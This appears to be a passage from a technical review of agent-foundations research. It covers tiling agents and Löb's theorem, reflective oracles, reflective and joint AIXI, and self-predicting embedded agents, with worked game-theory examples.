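Researchers have looked for ways to keep the chain going. In the discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant notes that agents using parametric polymorphism can always build another agent of the same kind, and can prove this. These agents still lose some ability to prove things, and a variant that keeps this ability is prone to procrastination. Suppose some robot must eventually press a button, and each robot may leave the job to its successor if it trusts the successor to make sure it gets done. Every robot then has the same reason to wait, and none presses the button, just as the agent with a sliding window never stopped in Hutter's stopping game. The obstacle from Löb's theorem is therefore not just technical, because an agent can be wrong to trust its successors without limit.

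The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand proof, but most of the agents in this dispute maximise expected utility instead. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities escape the obstacle. A robot that is 99% sure of its successor's proofs can build the successor without proving that they are right. Armstrong did not show that such agents preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Löb's theorem is therefore a serious problem for the Gödel machine but a weak argument against expected utility.

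The work on tiling takes the goal as given. The simplest results concern agents that accept any action good enough to meet a fixed goal, and the next simplest concern agents that improve on a fallback policy without looking for the best one. Both address whether a known goal survives a change of agent.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Agents have a similar problem when they reason about each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first is certain to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first should have chosen tails. They can't make their predictions by running each other's code, because each program would start running the other and they would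 never finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where $M$ may consult the same oracle. It has to satisfy

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0.$$

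If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer either way, including at random. This exception avoids the paradox that would otherwise arise from a program that queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies.

| Oracle's answer | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Does the answer satisfy the conditions? |
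|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, the answer should be no |
| Always no | 1 | No, the answer should be yes |
| Yes half the time | 1/2 | Yes, because either answer is allowed |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all programs at once. An agent can use it to choose actions by asking about a specially built coin. Suppose action 0 leads to \$20 and action 1 to \$15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

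$$\frac{u(\text{action 1})-u(\text{action 0})+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375,$$

and asks whether this is more than 1/2. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. The agent never has to simulate the world itself, which means that the world can contain other agents doing the same thing. Their programs are ordinary parts of the world's program, like its rocks and clouds.

When such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. But a game may have several equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and must both keep left or both keep right to avoid colliding. With one oracle they always keep left, with another they always keep right, and with a third they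 both choose at random and collide half the time. The robots coordinate in the first two cases only because they share an oracle that determines which side they keep to. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify.

### Agents in one another's priors

The agents discussed so far know what world they are in. An agent that has to learn this needs a grain of truth, as Kim and Lee's AIQI did, and here that includes the truth about the other learners. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why this is hard to arrange. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever and each player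 considers only policies that cooperate until some date, or until the other defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these policies is also in this set. If the set is expanded to include the policy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it, and the players then no longer have a correct hypothesis about each other.

Leike and colleagues construct a much larger set, which contains every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The best policy for a Bayesian learner over this set is also computable with the oracle, so an environment in the set can contain other learners as powerful as the agent reasoning about it. Replacing AIXI's prior with one over this set gives reflective AIXI, which, unlike the original, can appear among its own hypotheses.

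Reflective AIXI is also limit computable, whereas AIXI is limit computable only with a small margin of error. A program can guess the oracle's answers to the first few questions, check them by running the programs those questions are about for a limited time, and then add more questions and more precision. If it can't extend a set of guesses, it goes back and changes an earlier one. The guesses eventually settle on a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell when.

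A prior can make a learner act badly even when it contains a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two learners play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. The first could win every round by always playing heads, but each has a dogmatic prior that stops it from changing its play. If the learners explore by Thompson sampling instead, they converge towards a Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that this equilibrium need not be a good one, because constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

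Reflective oracles therefore answer the objection that agents in this tradition can't reason about their equals, but the agents' objectives are still external. In Fallenstein and colleagues' work, the utility function is a table listing the value of each outcome. Leike and colleagues' agents receive rewards between 0 and 1 with their percepts.

### Treating actions as something to predict

Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness failures, study Joint AIXI, a more direct repair that needs no oracle. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only the percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same laws account for the agent and its surroundings. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this simple idea fails.

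The change affects how the agent weighs its options. Suppose the same firm built a robot and the house it works in, and the robot doesn't know whether that firm is careful or careless. The careful firm's robots usually test the smoke alarm, and its houses rarely catch fire. Testing the alarm has no effect on the chance of a fire.

| Builder | Initial probability | Chance that the robot tests the alarm | Chance of a fire |
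|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 90% | 1% |
| Careless | 50% | 10% | 21% |

An agent like AIXI puts the chance of a fire at 11% whether or not it tests the alarm. Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the builder. If it tests the alarm, it puts the probability that the builder was careful at 90% and the chance of a fire at 3%. If it doesn't, it puts the chance of a fire at 19%. Joint AIXI would therefore give up some reward to test the alarm, even though testing doesn't prevent fires. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning and contrast it with causal reasoning, which considers only what an action causes.

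Joint AIXI also has trouble learning. Its hypotheses are simpler to compute than its own choices, so it may have no hypothesis that describes those choices correctly. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by supposing that an adversary picks the actions. They then consider one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward.

For some endless sequence of actions, joint AIXI provably never learns the copying rule properly. It keeps giving noticeable probability to other outcomes, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to 0. AIXI doesn't have this problem. If the copying rule has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's prior, the probability it gives to the correct run can never fall below 1/1,000.

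Part of the trouble comes from the missing probability in a semimeasure. If joint AIXI normalises its predictions at each step, it learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks. This counts in favour of normalisation in the dispute over what missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to stochastic environments, but leave the question open.

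The proof of failure is limited because it relies on a sequence of actions that no program can compute and that joint AIXI might never choose. Nobody knows whether the agent would do badly if it chose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated alternative, with one serious limitation. It has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. By contrast, the Gödel machine can reason about faster code, but only as far as it can prove things.

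### What self-prediction adds

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two repairs. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent itself behaves and learns, along with everything around it. The agent predicts its own future actions as well as its percepts. Reflective oracles provide the grain of truth, so several such agents can hold correct beliefs about one another, including about each other's beliefs.

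An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it treats its policy and its environment as independent. The embedded agents drop that assumption, so they can learn about others by observing themselves. This makes sense where agents have something in common, such as copies of one AI model or animals that share genes. The paper proves that a universal prior always contains some connection between agents, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

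Suppose each of two agents needs a program of 1,000 bits and the rest of the universe needs 200. If the programs are unrelated, the universe takes about 2,200 bits to describe. If they are identical, it takes perhaps 1,210, including 10 bits to say that the same program runs twice. The prior probability that the second agent runs the same program as the first is therefore far higher than the probability that it runs any particular unrelated program. But there are so many unrelated programs that together they start out about 1,000 times as likely as the identical one. If the second agent then makes ten yes-or-no choices that match the first agent's, and a typical unrelated program would have matched each with a probability of one half, the odds become roughly even.

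These beliefs can change what an agent does. Take a single prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Then

$$\text{cooperating is worth } 3q,\qquad \text{defecting is worth } q+5(1-q)=5-4q.$$

Cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself has a $q$ of 1 and cooperates. Earlier work obtained this kind of cooperation mostly by letting agents read each other's code or by giving them a similarity score. Here the agent infers the similarity.

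Whether it should cooperate is a separate question. A causal reasoner defects, because its choice can't change the copy's and defecting earns 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. The paper argues for the evidential answer, on the grounds that embedded agents are right to use what they know about their similarity to others. But a model in which an agent predicts itself could be combined with either rule, so the mathematics alone does not determine which rule is right.

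The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. A related weakness of this convergence result is that these beliefs may be wrong about choices the agent never makes. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects others to mirror its choice may never find out how they would have reacted to a defection.

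Self-prediction fills part of the gap in AIXI, whose hypotheses do not predict its own actions. A courier robot that considers universes in which a fault makes it avoid offices from step 500 onwards can predict that its behaviour will change. However, self-predicting agents are still reinforcement learners, and their rewards come from outside. The robot can foresee that it will stop visiting offices, but it cannot represent that its list of offices has changed rather than its steering.
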